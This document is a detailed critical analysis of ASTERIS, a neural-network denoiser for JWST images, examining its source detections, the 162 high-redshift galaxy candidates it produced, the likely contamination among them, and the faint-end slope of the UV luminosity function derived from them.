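where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_s^2$ that of the real structure. A score of 0.37 means that the noise has 3.4 times the variance of the galaxy's structure, and 0.67 means that the two are about equal. Plain stacking would reach 0.67 with about 28 exposures. For the arc, it would need about 24 to reach 0.81. By this estimate, the improvement is real but smaller than the one for detecting sources.

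Simple smoothing could also score well. On independent noise, the one-pixel Gaussian kernel from the mock-star benchmark cuts the variance by a factor of 12.6. By the same formula, this reduction would raise the spiral's score from 0.37 to nearly 0.9 if the arms were much wider than the kernel. The real score would be lower because neighbouring pixels share noise and smoothing blurs narrow features. Still, Guo gives SSIM values only for plain stacking and ASTERIS, so the comparison doesn't show that a neural network reveals faint arms better than a simple filter.

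Guo and colleagues report similar improvements for a group of faint, diffuse galaxies in F444W, but give no score. For all three objects, they also plot the brightness along a line through the image, alongside the brightness along the same line in the long stack. These plots are in some ways more useful than the SSIM because they can show whether a particular peak has the right position and height.

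### Held-out detectors

The team reserved different detectors in each of the three test filters, but trained on images of the same areas through GLIMPSE's other filters:

| Test object | Filter | Reserved detectors | Other filters in training from these detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded field and lensed arc | F115W | A3, B2, B3 | F090W, F150W, F200W |
| Spiral galaxy | F090W | A1 | F115W, F150W, F200W |
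| Group of faint galaxies | F444W | A5 | F277W, F356W, F480M |

The test exposures came from a detector whose data weren't used in training, so the network can't have memorised the noise in those exposures or learned to subtract it.

Comparison with the long stack doesn't rule out that the network memorised the galaxies. A network trained on part of the field in F150W could in principle recognise the arrangement of sources in F115W and fill in a faint one from memory. That galaxy would be real, so the comparison would count it as a success. Memorisation on that scale is unlikely because the training was short and varied.

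The reserved and training data may also overlap slightly within the same filter. Atek and colleagues used a six-position dither partly to cover the gaps between the short-wavelength detectors. Sky near the edge of a reserved detector must therefore have fallen in some exposures on a neighbouring detector, which may have been in the training set.

The images from programme 4111, the Medium Bands, Mega Science survey, cover a different galaxy cluster, Abell 2744, and none of them were in the training data. Five of the survey's filters, including F070W and F140M, don't appear in the training data either. Guo and colleagues compare colour images from plain stacking and ASTERIS, and conclude that the network also reveals additional sources in this cluster.

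This is good evidence that the model works on another field, but the survey took only eight exposures in most filters, so it has no long stack to check the new sources against. A later survey, All the Little Things, could supply one. Atek and colleagues mention that it took deeper images of Abell 2744 in F070W and F090W, the two wide filters that programme 4111 used. Comparing ASTERIS's output with those images would test the model on real sources in an unfamiliar field.

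### Denoising all 168 exposures

The team then ran ASTERIS on the full GLIMPSE data. The network accepts only eight inputs, so they first averaged the exposures in eight groups of 21. Source Extractor found 229 sources in the crowded field, 60 (about 35%) more than the 169 it found in the plain stack of the same exposures. If ASTERIS lost any of those 169, more than 60 of its sources are new.

Guo presents this as a demonstration that ASTERIS can find additional sources without more observing time. This is weaker evidence than the eight-exposure test because no deeper F115W image of the field exists. Atek and colleagues list other NIRCam images of the cluster, but these reach magnitudes of only 28.5 to 29.

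The increase is also smaller than expected from a one-magnitude gain. If the number of sources continued to rise by a factor of 2.1 per magnitude, going one magnitude deeper would bring the count to about 350. At that rate, the count of 229 corresponds to a gain of only 0.4 magnitudes. The number of faint sources may rise more slowly at this depth, or more of them may blend together. ASTERIS may also help less when the stack is already this deep.

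ASTERIS might help less partly because these inputs differ from its training data. Each group of 21 exposures represents 4.9 hours of observing, more than six times the longest single exposure in training. Averaging reduces only the random noise, so errors that the exposures share make up a larger part of the noise than in any of the training data.

Some of those errors can look like sources. Atek and colleagues found that the standard flat fields, the calibration images that correct for uneven pixel sensitivity, left flaws that accumulated in the stack and produced many false sources. GLIMPSE used six main dither positions, with four tiny shifts at each, so the same part of the detector returned to nearly the same part of the sky many times. If a few neighbouring pixels read 0.6σ too high in every exposure, and they fall on a given patch of sky at one of the six positions, they raise that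 patch's average by 0.1σ. That is 0.3 times the noise in a stack of eight exposures, but 1.3 times the noise in a stack of 168.

The survey team made improved flat fields, which deepened the short-wavelength images by up to 0.2 magnitudes and the long-wavelength ones by up to 0.5. Guo and colleagues describe no such step and used default settings for the pipeline stage that applies flat fields, so some flat-field flaws probably remain in their images. If they assigned exposures to the eight groups at random, nearly every group would contain the same flaw, which would then resemble a faint source that appears in every input. Grouping exposures by pointing instead could confine the flaw to two of the eight inputs.

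### Checking the extra sources

The quickest check is to look for the same sources in other filters, since most real galaxies are visible in both F115W and F150W, while random noise in one doesn't repeat in the other. Combining GLIMPSE's F090W, F150W and F200W images would reach about magnitude 31.4 for a source equally bright in all three, half a magnitude deeper than F115W alone. The survey team's public catalogue of 73,621 sources already uses combined images of this kind, although they include F115W.

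A detector flaw could still appear in several filters if the telescope repeated the same pointings. The long-wavelength images would help because they come from separate detectors, but their PSF is at least twice as wide, which is a drawback in a crowded field. Hubble images don't contain NIRCam's flaws. According to *Other red dots* (2026), a study of possible magnified stars in the same field, two very wide Hubble filters reach magnitudes of 30.5 to 31. A match there would be strong evidence that a source is real, but a real galaxy could lack one if it is red or very distant, and therefore too faint at Hubble's shorter wavelengths.

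Splitting the F115W exposures into two halves would test whether ASTERIS's detections are random noise, without any other data. An astronomer could run ASTERIS on one half, list the sources that a plain stack of that half misses, and measure the light at those positions in a plain stack of the other half. Even if each source had an S/N of only 2, averaging 60 of them would give an S/N of about 15. If half the list were noise, it would drop to about 8. Putting three of the six main dither positions in each half would also test for detector flaws.

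The most direct check is to observe for longer, but going 0.4 magnitudes deeper than GLIMPSE by plain stacking would take about 45 more hours in F115W, and going a full magnitude deeper would take more than 200. Guo and colleagues suggest a test of the grouping method that takes less telescope time, in which 24 exposures are combined as eight groups of three and the results are compared with the full stack. The full stack is 1.1 magnitudes deeper than a stack of 24 exposures, so it could check most of the sources that ASTERIS would add.

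## The 162 candidate galaxies from the early universe

Guo and colleagues used ASTERIS to search the JADES Origins Field (JOF) for galaxies at redshifts of about 9 and above. They found 162, roughly three times as many as earlier searches of the field. Nearly all of these are candidates, meaning their redshifts are estimated from their brightness in different filters. Astronomers regard a galaxy as confirmed only when they have a spectrum, in which they can measure the wavelengths of particular features. A candidate may be a real object but much nearer than its estimated redshift suggests.

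### The Lyman break

Neutral hydrogen strongly absorbs ultraviolet light at 0.1216 μm, the wavelength of its Lyman-α line. Light that leaves a galaxy at a shorter wavelength stretches as it crosses the expanding universe, and somewhere on the way it reaches 0.1216 μm. The gas between the earliest galaxies contained so much neutral hydrogen that almost none of this light got through. Light that starts out at a longer wavelength only gets longer, so it survives. The spectrum of an early galaxy therefore drops to nearly zero at one wavelength, which astronomers call the Lyman break. It reaches the telescope at

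$$\lambda = 0.1216\ \mu\text{m}\times(1+z)$$

For a galaxy at z = 9, the break appears at 1.22 μm, inside the F115W filter. The galaxy is bright in F150W, faint in F115W and absent from F090W, so it is called an "F115W dropout". F115W dropouts lie at redshifts of roughly 9 to 12, F150W dropouts at 12 to 16 and F200W dropouts at 16 to 22.5.

Some much nearer galaxies have a similar step in their spectra, the Balmer break, which hydrogen in the atmospheres of stars produces at a wavelength of about 0.4 μm. That is about three times the wavelength of the Lyman break, so a galaxy can be mistaken for one whose 1 + z is about three times as large, as *JWST CAPERS* (Donnan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2026) explains. For example, a galaxy at z = 2.3 can look like one at z = 9. The Balmer break is weaker, and in star-forming galaxies it rarely exceeds 1.5 magnitudes, a factor of four in brightness.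 But if a galaxy is so faint that noise hides any remaining light at wavelengths shorter than the break, an astronomer can't tell a factor of four from a complete drop.

### Redshift, age and distance

News reports often put galaxies like these "13 billion light-years" away, a figure that converts the light's travel time of 13 billion years into a distance. The space between each galaxy and the Earth has expanded since the light set out, so the galaxy is now much farther away. The table uses the cosmological model the team adopted, in which the universe is about 13.5 billion years old.

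| Redshift | Lyman break arrives at | Age of the universe when the light left | Light-travel time | Present distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.22 μm | 540 million years | 12.9 billion years | 30.0 billion light-years |
| 12 | 1.58 μm | 360 million years | 13.1 billion years | 32.0 billion light-years |
| 16 | 2.07 μm | 240 million years | 13.2 billion years | 33.8 billion light-years |
| 22.5 | 2.86 μm | 150 million years | 13.3 billion years | 35.6 billion light-years |

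The travel time hardly changes down the table, while the age of the universe falls by more than two thirds. Age is more useful here because it shows how little time a galaxy had to form.

### Selecting the candidates

The team added the denoised images in three long-wavelength filters, F277W, F356W and F444W, and ran Source Extractor on the sum with a threshold of 1.3σ. They then measured every detected source at the same position in all 14 filters, using an aperture of 0.1-arcsecond radius. This gives a brightness, or at least an upper limit, even in filters where the source isn't visible.

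The next step was a set of rules adapted from an earlier search of the field. An F115W dropout has to pass all five:

- It is at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in F115W than in F150W, a factor of 3.3 in brightness.
- It has an S/N above 2 in every wide filter redder than F115W. Counting the medium-width filter F410M as well, it has an S/N above 5 in more than half of these filters, which means at least four out of six.
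- It is not detected in F090W, the only wide filter bluer than F115W.
- It is less than 1.0 magnitude fainter in F150W than in F277W, which excludes very red galaxies.
- The drop between F150W and F115W exceeds the difference between F277W and F150W by at least 1.3 magnitudes. A spectrum that slopes steadily, as a dusty galaxy's does, fails this rule.

F150W and F200W dropouts have to pass the same rules with redder filters.

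If a source has an S/N of 1 or less in the dropout filter, the team uses the 1σ noise level in place of its brightness, so the measured drop depends on the filter's depth. For example, a galaxy might have a magnitude of 31.0 in F150W and be undetectable in F115W. If the 5σ depth in F115W is 30.5, the 1σ level is magnitude 32.25, and the measured drop of 1.25 magnitudes is too small for the galaxy to be selected. With a depth of 31.3, the drop is 2.05 magnitudes and the galaxy passes. By deepening the dropout image, denoising can therefore add candidates that were already visible in the plain stack.

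The team then estimated redshifts with EAZY, a program that compares the measured brightness with template spectra of galaxies. For each redshift from 0.01 to 22.50, in steps of 0.01, it finds the best-fitting combination of templates and calculates

$$\chi^2(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{14}\frac{\big(F_i-T_i(z)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $F_i$ is the measured flux in filter $i$, $\sigma_i$ its uncertainty and $T_i$ the flux that the templates predict. The probability of each redshift is proportional to $e^{-\chi^2/2}$. An F115W dropout stayed on the list if more than half of its total probability lay above z = 8. The limits were 11 for F150W dropouts and 15 for F200W dropouts. The team gave EAZY no information about which kinds of galaxies are common, so before the fit a distant galaxy counts as no less likely than a nearby one.

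Finally, the researchers inspected every remaining source by eye and removed those contaminated by image artefacts or bright neighbours. A similar check removed about one source in six when the JADES survey team searched a larger area that includes the JOF, as Hainline, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5*.

The redshifts in the published list come from a second program, BEAGLE, which also estimates each galaxy's luminosity. The team restricted BEAGLE to redshifts of at least 8, 11 or 15, depending on the dropout filter. Its uncertainties therefore apply only if the galaxy really is distant, and don't include the chance that it is nearby.

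### What the search found

Astronomers express a galaxy's intrinsic ultraviolet brightness as an absolute magnitude, $M_{\text{UV}}$, the magnitude it would have at a standard distance of 32.6 light-years. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, so −16 is fainter than −17.

| Dropout filter | Candidates | Redshifts | Median redshift | $M_{\text{UV}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F115W | 125 | 8.7–11.3 | 9.5 | −20.2 to −15.7 |
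| F150W | 33 | 12.0–15.1 | 13.0 | −20.8 to −16.6 |
| F200W | 4 | 17.1–21.0 | 18.5 | −17.3 to −16.9 |

These are large numbers for one small field. For comparison, *The JWST Spectroscopic Properties of Galaxies at z=9-14* (2025) draws on several public surveys and includes spectra of 61 galaxies above z = 9.

The list probably contains 161 galaxies, not 162, because two entries seem to be the same galaxy. Entries 14642 and 40044 are 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of one pixel. Their redshifts are 12.12 and 12.11, and their luminosities differ by 0.2 magnitudes. The candidates' catalogue numbers also jump from 20812 to 35703, which suggests that the team merged the results of more than one detection run. Merging could easily have listed one galaxy twice.

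About 75% of the candidates, or roughly 120, are new. Earlier searches had reached an $M_{\text{UV}}$ of −17, and the new list extends about a magnitude fainter. But only 54 of the 162 candidates are fainter than −17, so at least 65 of the new ones are as luminous as galaxies that earlier searches could find in favourable cases. Guo says ASTERIS yields more candidates because it detects fainter sources and measures known sources well enough to determine their redshifts. The luminosities suggest that the better measurements, together with the deeper dropout filters, account for much of the increase.

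ASTERIS recovered every galaxy in the field that earlier spectra had confirmed. The best known is JADES-GS-z14-0, at z = 14.18, which appears on the new list at 14.32. Recovering confirmed galaxies is a useful check, but this one was easy to recover because it is the brightest on the list, with an $M_{\text{UV}}$ of −20.8. ASTERIS also recovered all the candidates that more than one earlier search had found. It must have missed some that appeared in only one search, because the earlier searches had found around 50 candidates and about 40 of them, a quarter of the 162, are on the new list.

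Agreement with earlier candidates is also weaker evidence than agreement with spectra. Hainline and colleagues rechecked 14 JOF candidates above z = 11 that their survey team had published in 2024, and kept only eight. With updated measurements, one of the other six moved to z = 3.37, and the rest no longer fitted a high redshift clearly better than a low one.

### From z = 9.45 to z = 2.08

One source shows how a deeper image can correct a redshift. In the plain stack, the source had an S/N below 2 in F090W, which counts as a non-detection, and its best-fit redshift was 9.45. In the ASTERIS image, its S/N in F090W was 4.7, and the best-fit redshift fell to 2.08.

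At z = 9.45, intergalactic hydrogen would absorb all the galaxy's light below 1.27 μm, so none would reach the F090W filter, which is centred at 0.90 μm. At z = 2.08, a break at 0.4 μm would appear at almost the same wavelength, 1.23 μm, but the galaxy would still be faintly visible at shorter wavelengths. Faint light in F090W therefore favours the lower redshift, which means we see the galaxy when the universe was about 3.1 billion years old, not 500 million. The team removed the source from the candidates and lists it separately.

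Denoising could also cause the opposite error. If the network treats a nearby galaxy's weak F090W and F115W light as noise and dims it, the galaxy's Balmer break looks like a complete drop. The mock-star test showed no such dimming, but it tended to leave out the faintest measurements, which matter most for a non-detection.

Ordinary noise causes the same confusion. For example, a nearby galaxy with a magnitude of 31.0 in F150W and a Balmer break of 1.0 magnitude has a flux of 0.58 nJy in F115W. It passes the 1.3-magnitude rule if its measured F115W flux is below 0.44 nJy. With a 5σ depth of magnitude 31, the noise is 0.29 nJy, so this happens nearly a third of the time. Most such galaxies would then fail one of the other rules, but nearby galaxies greatly outnumber distant ones, so even a small share of them could add many false candidates.

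Guo and colleagues tested their selection with more than a million mock galaxies, all at redshifts between 7 and 25. This test measures how many distant galaxies the search misses. To measure how many nearer galaxies it wrongly includes, they could add mock galaxies at redshifts of 1 to 6 to the individual exposures, run ASTERIS and count how many are selected as candidates.

### The candidate at z = 17

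All four F200W dropouts would be more distant than any confirmed galaxy. Guo and colleagues present one of them, entry 10461, in detail. Its best-fitting redshift is 17.08, which would place it about 220 million years after the Big Bang, and EAZY gives a probability of 0.9 that its redshift is at least 8. The alternative is a dwarf galaxy at z = 2.1 with a stellar mass of about 25 million suns and so much dust that only about one-sixtieth of its visible light escapes. The dust would have to make the galaxy red enough to explain the observed drop near 2.2 μm, because a Balmer break at z = 2.1 would appear near 1.2 μm.

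A probability of 0.9, or odds of nine to one, is based on the assumption that both kinds of galaxies are equally common. If dusty dwarfs of the right brightness were ten times as common on the sky as galaxies at z = 17, the odds would fall to nine to ten, a probability of 47%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a galaxy that small with that much dust would be unusual, which favours the high redshift.

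A third possibility is that the source is a transient, an object such as a supernova that brightens and then fades. EAZY can't consider this because it compares the measurements only with galaxies. Hainline and colleagues found a source within 0.04 arcseconds of the same position in the JADES survey's images, but they rejected it and suggest that it may be a transient. Their best-fitting redshift was 20.29. They doubted the source because it was very red and much fainter in F300M and F335M than in F277W, F356W, F410M and F444W. F300M and F335M cover wavelengths in the middle of that range, so a galaxy at this redshift should not nearly disappear in them. The source's S/N was above 5 in F277W, F356W and F444W, so ASTERIS was not needed to detect it, although Guo and colleagues describe it as a source that plain stacking did not reveal.

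The timing of the JWST observations fits this explanation. The F277W, F410M and F444W exposures come from programme 1210. All the F300M exposures and 30 of the 39 in F335M come from programme 3215, which observed the field about a year later. An object that faded between the two programmes would look bright in the first set of exposures and faint in the second. An artefact in the first programme's images would leave the same pattern. Either explanation is more likely than a galaxy at z = 17.

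The other three F200W dropouts, at estimated redshifts of 18.42, 18.54 and 21.04, need similar checks. Such sources are visible only in filters that NIRCam records with its two long-wavelength detectors, so a flaw in one detector could in principle appear in all of those filters. F115W dropouts are less vulnerable to this problem because they must also be visible in F150W and F200W, which use different detectors.

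### How often candidates turn out to be real

Spectra have overturned candidates at these redshifts before. Early in JWST's mission, astronomers found a bright source, CEERS-93316, with an apparent redshift of about 16. In 2023, Arrabal Haro and colleagues showed that it was a dusty star-forming galaxy at z = 4.91, as *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation* (2026) recounts. Strong emission lines had skewed the earlier fits. At the galaxy's true redshift, a bright oxygen line falls in F277W and a bright hydrogen line falls near 3.9 μm, where F356W, F410M and F444W meet. The lines raised the brightness in all four filters, so the galaxy seemed to have a sharp break at slightly shorter wavelengths.

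The most systematic test so far is CAPERS, a JWST programme that took spectra of 327 candidates with estimated redshifts of 8.5 or more. Donnan and colleagues obtained secure redshifts for 183 of them, and only 48 were at 8.5 or above. The programme deliberately included doubtful candidates to find out which selection rules work. For each rule, the table below gives the share of selected candidates whose estimated redshifts proved roughly right, and the share of the 48 distant galaxies that the rule kept.

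| Selection rule | Redshift roughly right | Distant galaxies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting redshift only | 35% | 79% |
| Break of more than 1.5 magnitudes | 70% | 30% |
| S/N above 5, and $\chi^2$ worse by more than 9 at low redshift | 69% | 51% |
| Fit that allows for how common each kind of galaxy is | 77% | 69% |

The last rule worked best, but ASTERIS's search doesn't use it. Its threshold for the break, 1.3 magnitudes, is also slightly below the 1.5 magnitudes that Balmer breaks rarely exceed. If the success rates for the best-fitting redshift and the last rule applied directly to the 162 candidates, between 57 and 125 of them would be real.

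The CAPERS results don't apply directly to ASTERIS's candidates, which were selected using more filters but are much fainter. The JOF has images in 14 JWST filters, while the CAPERS fields have eight. The extra filters are narrower, which helps to tell an emission line from a break. ASTERIS's candidates also had to meet several selection criteria at once. However, most CAPERS targets with secure redshifts were brighter than about magnitude 28, whereas an ASTERIS candidate with an absolute magnitude of −17 at z = 9.5 has an apparent magnitude of about 30.4. Measurements of such a faint galaxy are less precise, so its redshift is harder to establish.

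Brighter samples are less contaminated. *JADES Data Release 4 Paper I* (2025), which describes 3,297 galaxies with reliable redshifts from the survey's spectra, reports only modest contamination among galaxies that are bright in the ultraviolet. The brighter F115W dropouts on the new list are therefore probably more reliable than the faint ones.

In CAPERS, agreement between searches was a strong sign that a candidate was real. When only one group had selected a target, its redshift proved right about 7% of the time, compared with about 100% when five groups had. Three quarters of ASTERIS's candidates appear in no earlier list, so they lack the support that best predicted success in CAPERS. Many of them are too faint for an ordinary search to find, so their absence from earlier lists doesn't mean that anyone rejected them.

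Redshift estimates have been least reliable for the most distant candidates. All 33 CAPERS candidates with estimated redshifts above 13 and secure spectra turned out to have much lower redshifts. Another target, MoM-z14, is the most distant galaxy confirmed so far, but CAPERS couldn't measure its redshift because its Lyman break fell in a gap between the spectrograph's detectors. ASTERIS's list has 20 entries above z = 13, including JADES-GS-z14-0.

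Even genuine early galaxies tend to be slightly nearer than their estimated redshifts suggest. In CAPERS, the estimates were too high by an average of 0.37. *Spectroscopic confirmation of a large and luminous galaxy with weak emission lines* (2026) reports a redshift of 13.53 from the spectrum of PAN-z14-1, a galaxy outside that sample, compared with an estimate of 14.43 from filters. Lowering every redshift on ASTERIS's list by 0.37 would put eight of the 33 F150W dropouts below z = 12.

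### Training on the searched field

The network trained on JOF exposures in 12 of the field's 14 filters. F200W and F356W were left out, presumably because 12 exposures each are too few for training. ASTERIS trained only on noisy exposures, without labels identifying distant galaxies, so testing it on the same data was not the serious mistake it would be in supervised learning, where the training data include the right answers. Training on the images to be cleaned can even help, because the network learns their particular noise.

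Any noise peaks the network memorised in the JOF are unlikely to have produced many candidates. An F115W dropout must have an S/N above 5 in at least four filters, so a memorised peak in F277W would have to coincide with separate peaks in several others. F200W provides a further check, because every F115W dropout must be visible in it and the network was not trained on the field's F200W exposures.

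Memorising real galaxies could cause a different error. If the network learned where a galaxy lies from its F150W exposures, it might add a trace of light at the same place in F115W, which would weaken the galaxy's break and make the search more likely to miss it. Training on the JOF is a smaller concern than nearby galaxies being mistaken for distant ones.

### Waiting for spectra

The most distant confirmed galaxy is MoM-z14, at z = 14.44, according to both Donnan and colleagues and *How JWST is Revolutionizing Our View of Early Galaxy Formation*, which appeared in October 2026. Ten of ASTERIS's candidates have higher estimated redshifts, so none of them had been confirmed at those redshifts by then. None of the ten is among the 19 sources that Hainline and colleagues list above z = 14, but their absence is only weak evidence against them, because most are faint enough that an ordinary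 search could miss them.

Other candidates beyond z = 15 also remain unconfirmed. *Strong Gravitational Lensing with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) mentions magnified candidates at z = 16 and beyond that still lack spectra. Hainline and colleagues describe a source in another JADES field, JADES-GN+189.15982+62.28899, with an estimated redshift of about 16.5. Its 2.5-hour JWST spectrum fits a very distant galaxy and lacks the strong emission lines that showed CEERS-93316 was closer than first estimated, but it is too noisy to establish a redshift.

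That source has a magnitude of 29.0 in F277W. A galaxy with the luminosity and redshift that Guo and colleagues give for entry 10461 would be about magnitude 30.9, or six times fainter. By the √M rule, a spectrum of the same poor quality would take more than 90 hours. The deepest spectra in the JADES survey took up to 70 hours, and *JADES Data Release 4 -- Paper II* (2025) calls them the deepest so far of galaxies not magnified by a gravitational lens. A new image would be a better use of the telescope for this candidate. Repeating programme 1210's 11.5 hours of F277W exposures would show whether the source has faded.

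The F115W dropouts are more promising targets for spectra. JWST's spectrograph can observe many galaxies at once, and astronomers can identify a galaxy from a few narrow emission lines even when the rest of its light is too faint to measure. The spectrograph's range extends to 5.3 μm, so it can detect the strong oxygen line emitted at 0.5007 μm up to a redshift of about 9.6. Slightly more than half of the 125 F115W dropouts are within this redshift limit. One long observation of a few dozen of them, including some of the faintest, would give the first direct measurement of how many are at the redshifts Guo and colleagues estimated.

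## What the candidates say about the number of faint early galaxies

Guo and colleagues used the candidates to estimate the ultraviolet (UV) luminosity function, which is the number of galaxies per unit of volume at each brightness, measured as absolute UV magnitude. They calculated one function for the 125 F115W dropouts, at redshifts of about 9 to 12, and another for the 33 F150W dropouts, at about 12 to 16. The four F200W dropouts were too few for a third. Both functions rise steeply towards fainter galaxies, and the team concludes that there were more faint galaxies than theoretical models predict.

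### Why faint galaxies matter

For the first few hundred million years after the Big Bang, nearly all the gas between galaxies was neutral hydrogen. Ultraviolet light then split the atoms into protons and electrons. This process, called reionization, ended when the universe was roughly a billion years old. In *The z ≳ 9 galaxy UV luminosity function*, Whitler, Stark and colleagues (2025) cite substantial evidence that galaxies could have supplied most of the ultraviolet light needed. How early galaxies could have started reionizing the gas depends partly on how many faint ones there were.

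The number of faint galaxies at luminosity $L$ is proportional to $L^{\alpha}$, where α is the faint-end slope. Going one magnitude fainter therefore multiplies the number of galaxies by $10^{-0.4(\alpha+1)}$, while each galaxy emits 2.512 times less light.

| Slope α | Change in number per magnitude | Change in total light per magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | × 2.5 | × 1.0 |
| −2.28 | × 3.3 | × 1.3 |
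| −2.45 | × 3.8 | × 1.5 |

With a slope of −2, the faint galaxies in each one-magnitude interval emit the same total light, and with a steeper slope, the fainter intervals emit more. In either case, the total would be infinite if the trend continued to ever fainter galaxies, so the luminosity function must flatten or stop somewhere.

### From candidates to densities

The JADES Origins Field (JOF) covers 9.08 square arcminutes of sky. Between redshifts of 9 and 12, it takes in a column of space about 27 million light-years wide and 2 billion long, measured at the universe's present size. The column's volume is about 42,000 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec, or Mpc, is 3.26 million light-years).

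A search misses some of the galaxies in this column, so the team replaced the true volume with an effective one:

$$V_{\text{eff}}(M_{\text{UV}})=\int C(M_{\text{UV}},z)\,\Omega\,\frac{dV}{dz\,d\Omega}\,dz$$

Here $C$ is the completeness, $\Omega$ is the area of the field, and the last factor is the volume per unit of area and redshift. Each candidate adds $1/V_{\text{eff}}$ to the density in its magnitude bin. If completeness were 50% throughout the column, the effective volume would be 21,000 cubic megaparsecs and each candidate would count as two galaxies.

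The team measured completeness by adding mock galaxies to the JOF images and repeating the search. They used 200,000 mock galaxies to test detection and 1.26 million to test selection. Completeness did not exceed about 78% because some mock galaxies overlapped other objects. It averaged about 10% in the faintest bins, centred on magnitudes of −16.1 for F115W dropouts and −16.5 for F150W dropouts.

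The 10% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the supplement describes adding the mock galaxies to finished mosaics, not to individual exposures, and doesn't mention running ASTERIS afterwards. If the team skipped that step, the test missed any galaxies that ASTERIS erases, and the true completeness is lower. Second, the result depends on the galaxies' assumed sizes, which the team took from an empirical relation between size and luminosity. A larger galaxy is harder to detect because the same light is spread over more noisy pixels. If the true completeness were 5%, the density in the faintest bin would double.

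Finally, the team fitted each set of densities with a Schechter function, a standard formula that Paul Schechter introduced in 1976:

$$\Phi=0.921\,\Phi^*\,x^{\alpha+1}\,e^{-x},\qquad x=10^{0.4(M^*-M_{\text{UV}})}$$

Here $x$ is a galaxy's luminosity divided by that of a galaxy at the characteristic magnitude $M^*$. The exponential makes galaxies much brighter than $M^*$ very rare. For much fainter galaxies it is close to 1, which leaves the power law with slope α. The normalisation Φ* moves the whole curve up or down. The JOF contains too few bright galaxies to determine $M^*$, so the team fixed it at −20.32, the value that Whitler and colleagues found in a larger area. That left two free parameters:

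| Dropouts | Φ* (per Mpc³ per magnitude) | Slope α |
|---|---|---|
| F115W | 7.09 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.45 ± 0.03 |
| F150W | 3.82 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.28 ± 0.02 |

### When one candidate counts as ten galaxies

Eleven of the F115W dropouts have listed magnitudes of −16.4 or fainter, which puts them roughly in the faintest bin. At 10% completeness, they count as 110 galaxies. If five of the eleven were nearby galaxies mistaken for distant ones, they would account for 50 of the 110, because the correction for distant galaxies that the search missed multiplies contaminants by the same factor.

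The effect on the slope is easy to calculate if only two bins determine it. Suppose they are two magnitudes apart, at −18.1 and −16.1, and a share $f$ of the candidates in the fainter one is false. Removing them changes the slope by

$$\Delta\alpha=-\frac{\log_{10}(1-f)}{0.4\times2}$$

Contamination changes a fit less when the fit includes more bins. The last column below assumes four equally weighted bins, one magnitude apart, with contamination only in the faintest.

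| False share in the faintest bin | Slope from two bins | Slope from four bins |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.45 | −2.45 |
| 5% | −2.42 | −2.43 |
| 25% | −2.29 | −2.36 |
| 50% | −2.07 | −2.22 |
| 65% | −1.88 | −2.11 |

If 5% to 9% of the candidates are false, that is enough to move the slope by 0.03, its quoted error. The success rates from the CAPERS spectra would imply that 23% to 65% are false, although those spectra are of brighter candidates. Contamination probably increases towards the faint end, where redshifts are least certain. If it were instead the same in every bin, the slope would stay at −2.45 and only Φ* would fall.

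The published curve is also higher at the faint end than a simple count suggests. At a magnitude of −16.1, it gives 0.018 galaxies per cubic megaparsec per magnitude. For a bin 0.8 magnitudes wide, that is about 600 galaxies in the column, so a search with 10% completeness should find about 60, but the team found 11. Part of the gap may arise because the team's method weights each candidate by its own completeness, which could be far below 10% for the faintest. The method also randomly varies the magnitudes within their uncertainties, which can move brighter candidates into the bin. The curve may also lie above the data there. Whatever the reason, the faint end of the curve depends on corrections much larger than the number of candidates.

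### The quoted errors are too small

Counting alone produces a larger error than ±0.03. For a Schechter function with a fixed $M^*$ and perfectly known completeness, the smallest error that $N$ galaxies allow on the slope is about

$$\sigma_\alpha=\frac{1}{0.4\ln(10)\,s\sqrt N}$$

where $s$ is the scatter of their absolute magnitudes. The F115W dropouts have a scatter of 0.62 magnitudes, which gives an error of 0.16. The 33 F150W dropouts have a scatter of 0.74, which gives 0.26. The published errors are 5 and 13 times smaller, and the smaller sample has the smaller one. They may measure only how closely the binned points follow the fitted curve.

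Guo and colleagues report larger uncertainties for the densities themselves. Random counting, or Poisson, error exceeds 20% in any bin with fewer than 25 candidates. Cosmic variance adds about another 20%, because galaxies cluster together and a narrow column can pass through more or fewer clusters than average. The team says this doesn't affect its conclusions. Cosmic variance should affect the slope less than it affects Φ*, because a crowded region contains more galaxies of every brightness.

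The fixed $M^*$ matters less. Whitler and colleagues give its uncertainty as about half a magnitude. Changing it by that much shifts the slope by around 0.03 at the brightness of a typical ASTERIS candidate, and by more for brighter ones.

Errors in the measured luminosities can also bias the slope. Faint galaxies outnumber bright ones, so errors move more faint galaxies into a brighter bin than bright galaxies out of it. With a slope of −2.45, an error of 0.1 magnitudes raises the measured density by 1%, and an error of 0.5 magnitudes raises it by 25%. Because errors grow towards the faint end, the slope comes out too steep. Whitler and colleagues correct for this by tracking both the true and the recovered magnitude of every mock galaxy. Guo and colleagues instead vary the measured magnitudes at random, which adds scatter without removing the bias.

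With all this included, a realistic error on the first slope is at least 0.2, so the difference of 0.17 between the two ASTERIS slopes is too small to show that the slope changed over time.

### Comparison with the wider JADES survey

Whitler and colleagues searched 163.5 square arcminutes, 18 times the area of the JOF, with conventionally stacked images. Their slopes of −2.36 and −2.23, with errors of about 0.2 and 0.3, agree with the ASTERIS values. They used 309 F115W dropouts and 63 F150W dropouts, about twice as many as ASTERIS found, yet their errors are 6 to 16 times larger.

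The densities in this table also agree. They are given in galaxies per 1,000 cubic megaparsecs per magnitude, and the ASTERIS values come from the fitted curves.

| Dropouts | $M_{\text{UV}}$ | ASTERIS | Whitler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| F115W | −18.4 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |
| F115W | −17.4 | 3.0 | 2.5–4.1 |
| F150W | −18.5 | 0.25 | 0.21–0.38 |
| F150W | −17.5 | 0.9 | 0.4–1.0 |

This is good evidence that ASTERIS measures brightness properly, but it does little to show that the candidates are distant. The larger survey includes the JOF, and its faintest candidates come from only about 12 square arcminutes of very deep images. Guo and colleagues also adapted their selection rules from that survey, so the same kinds of nearby galaxies could contaminate both samples.

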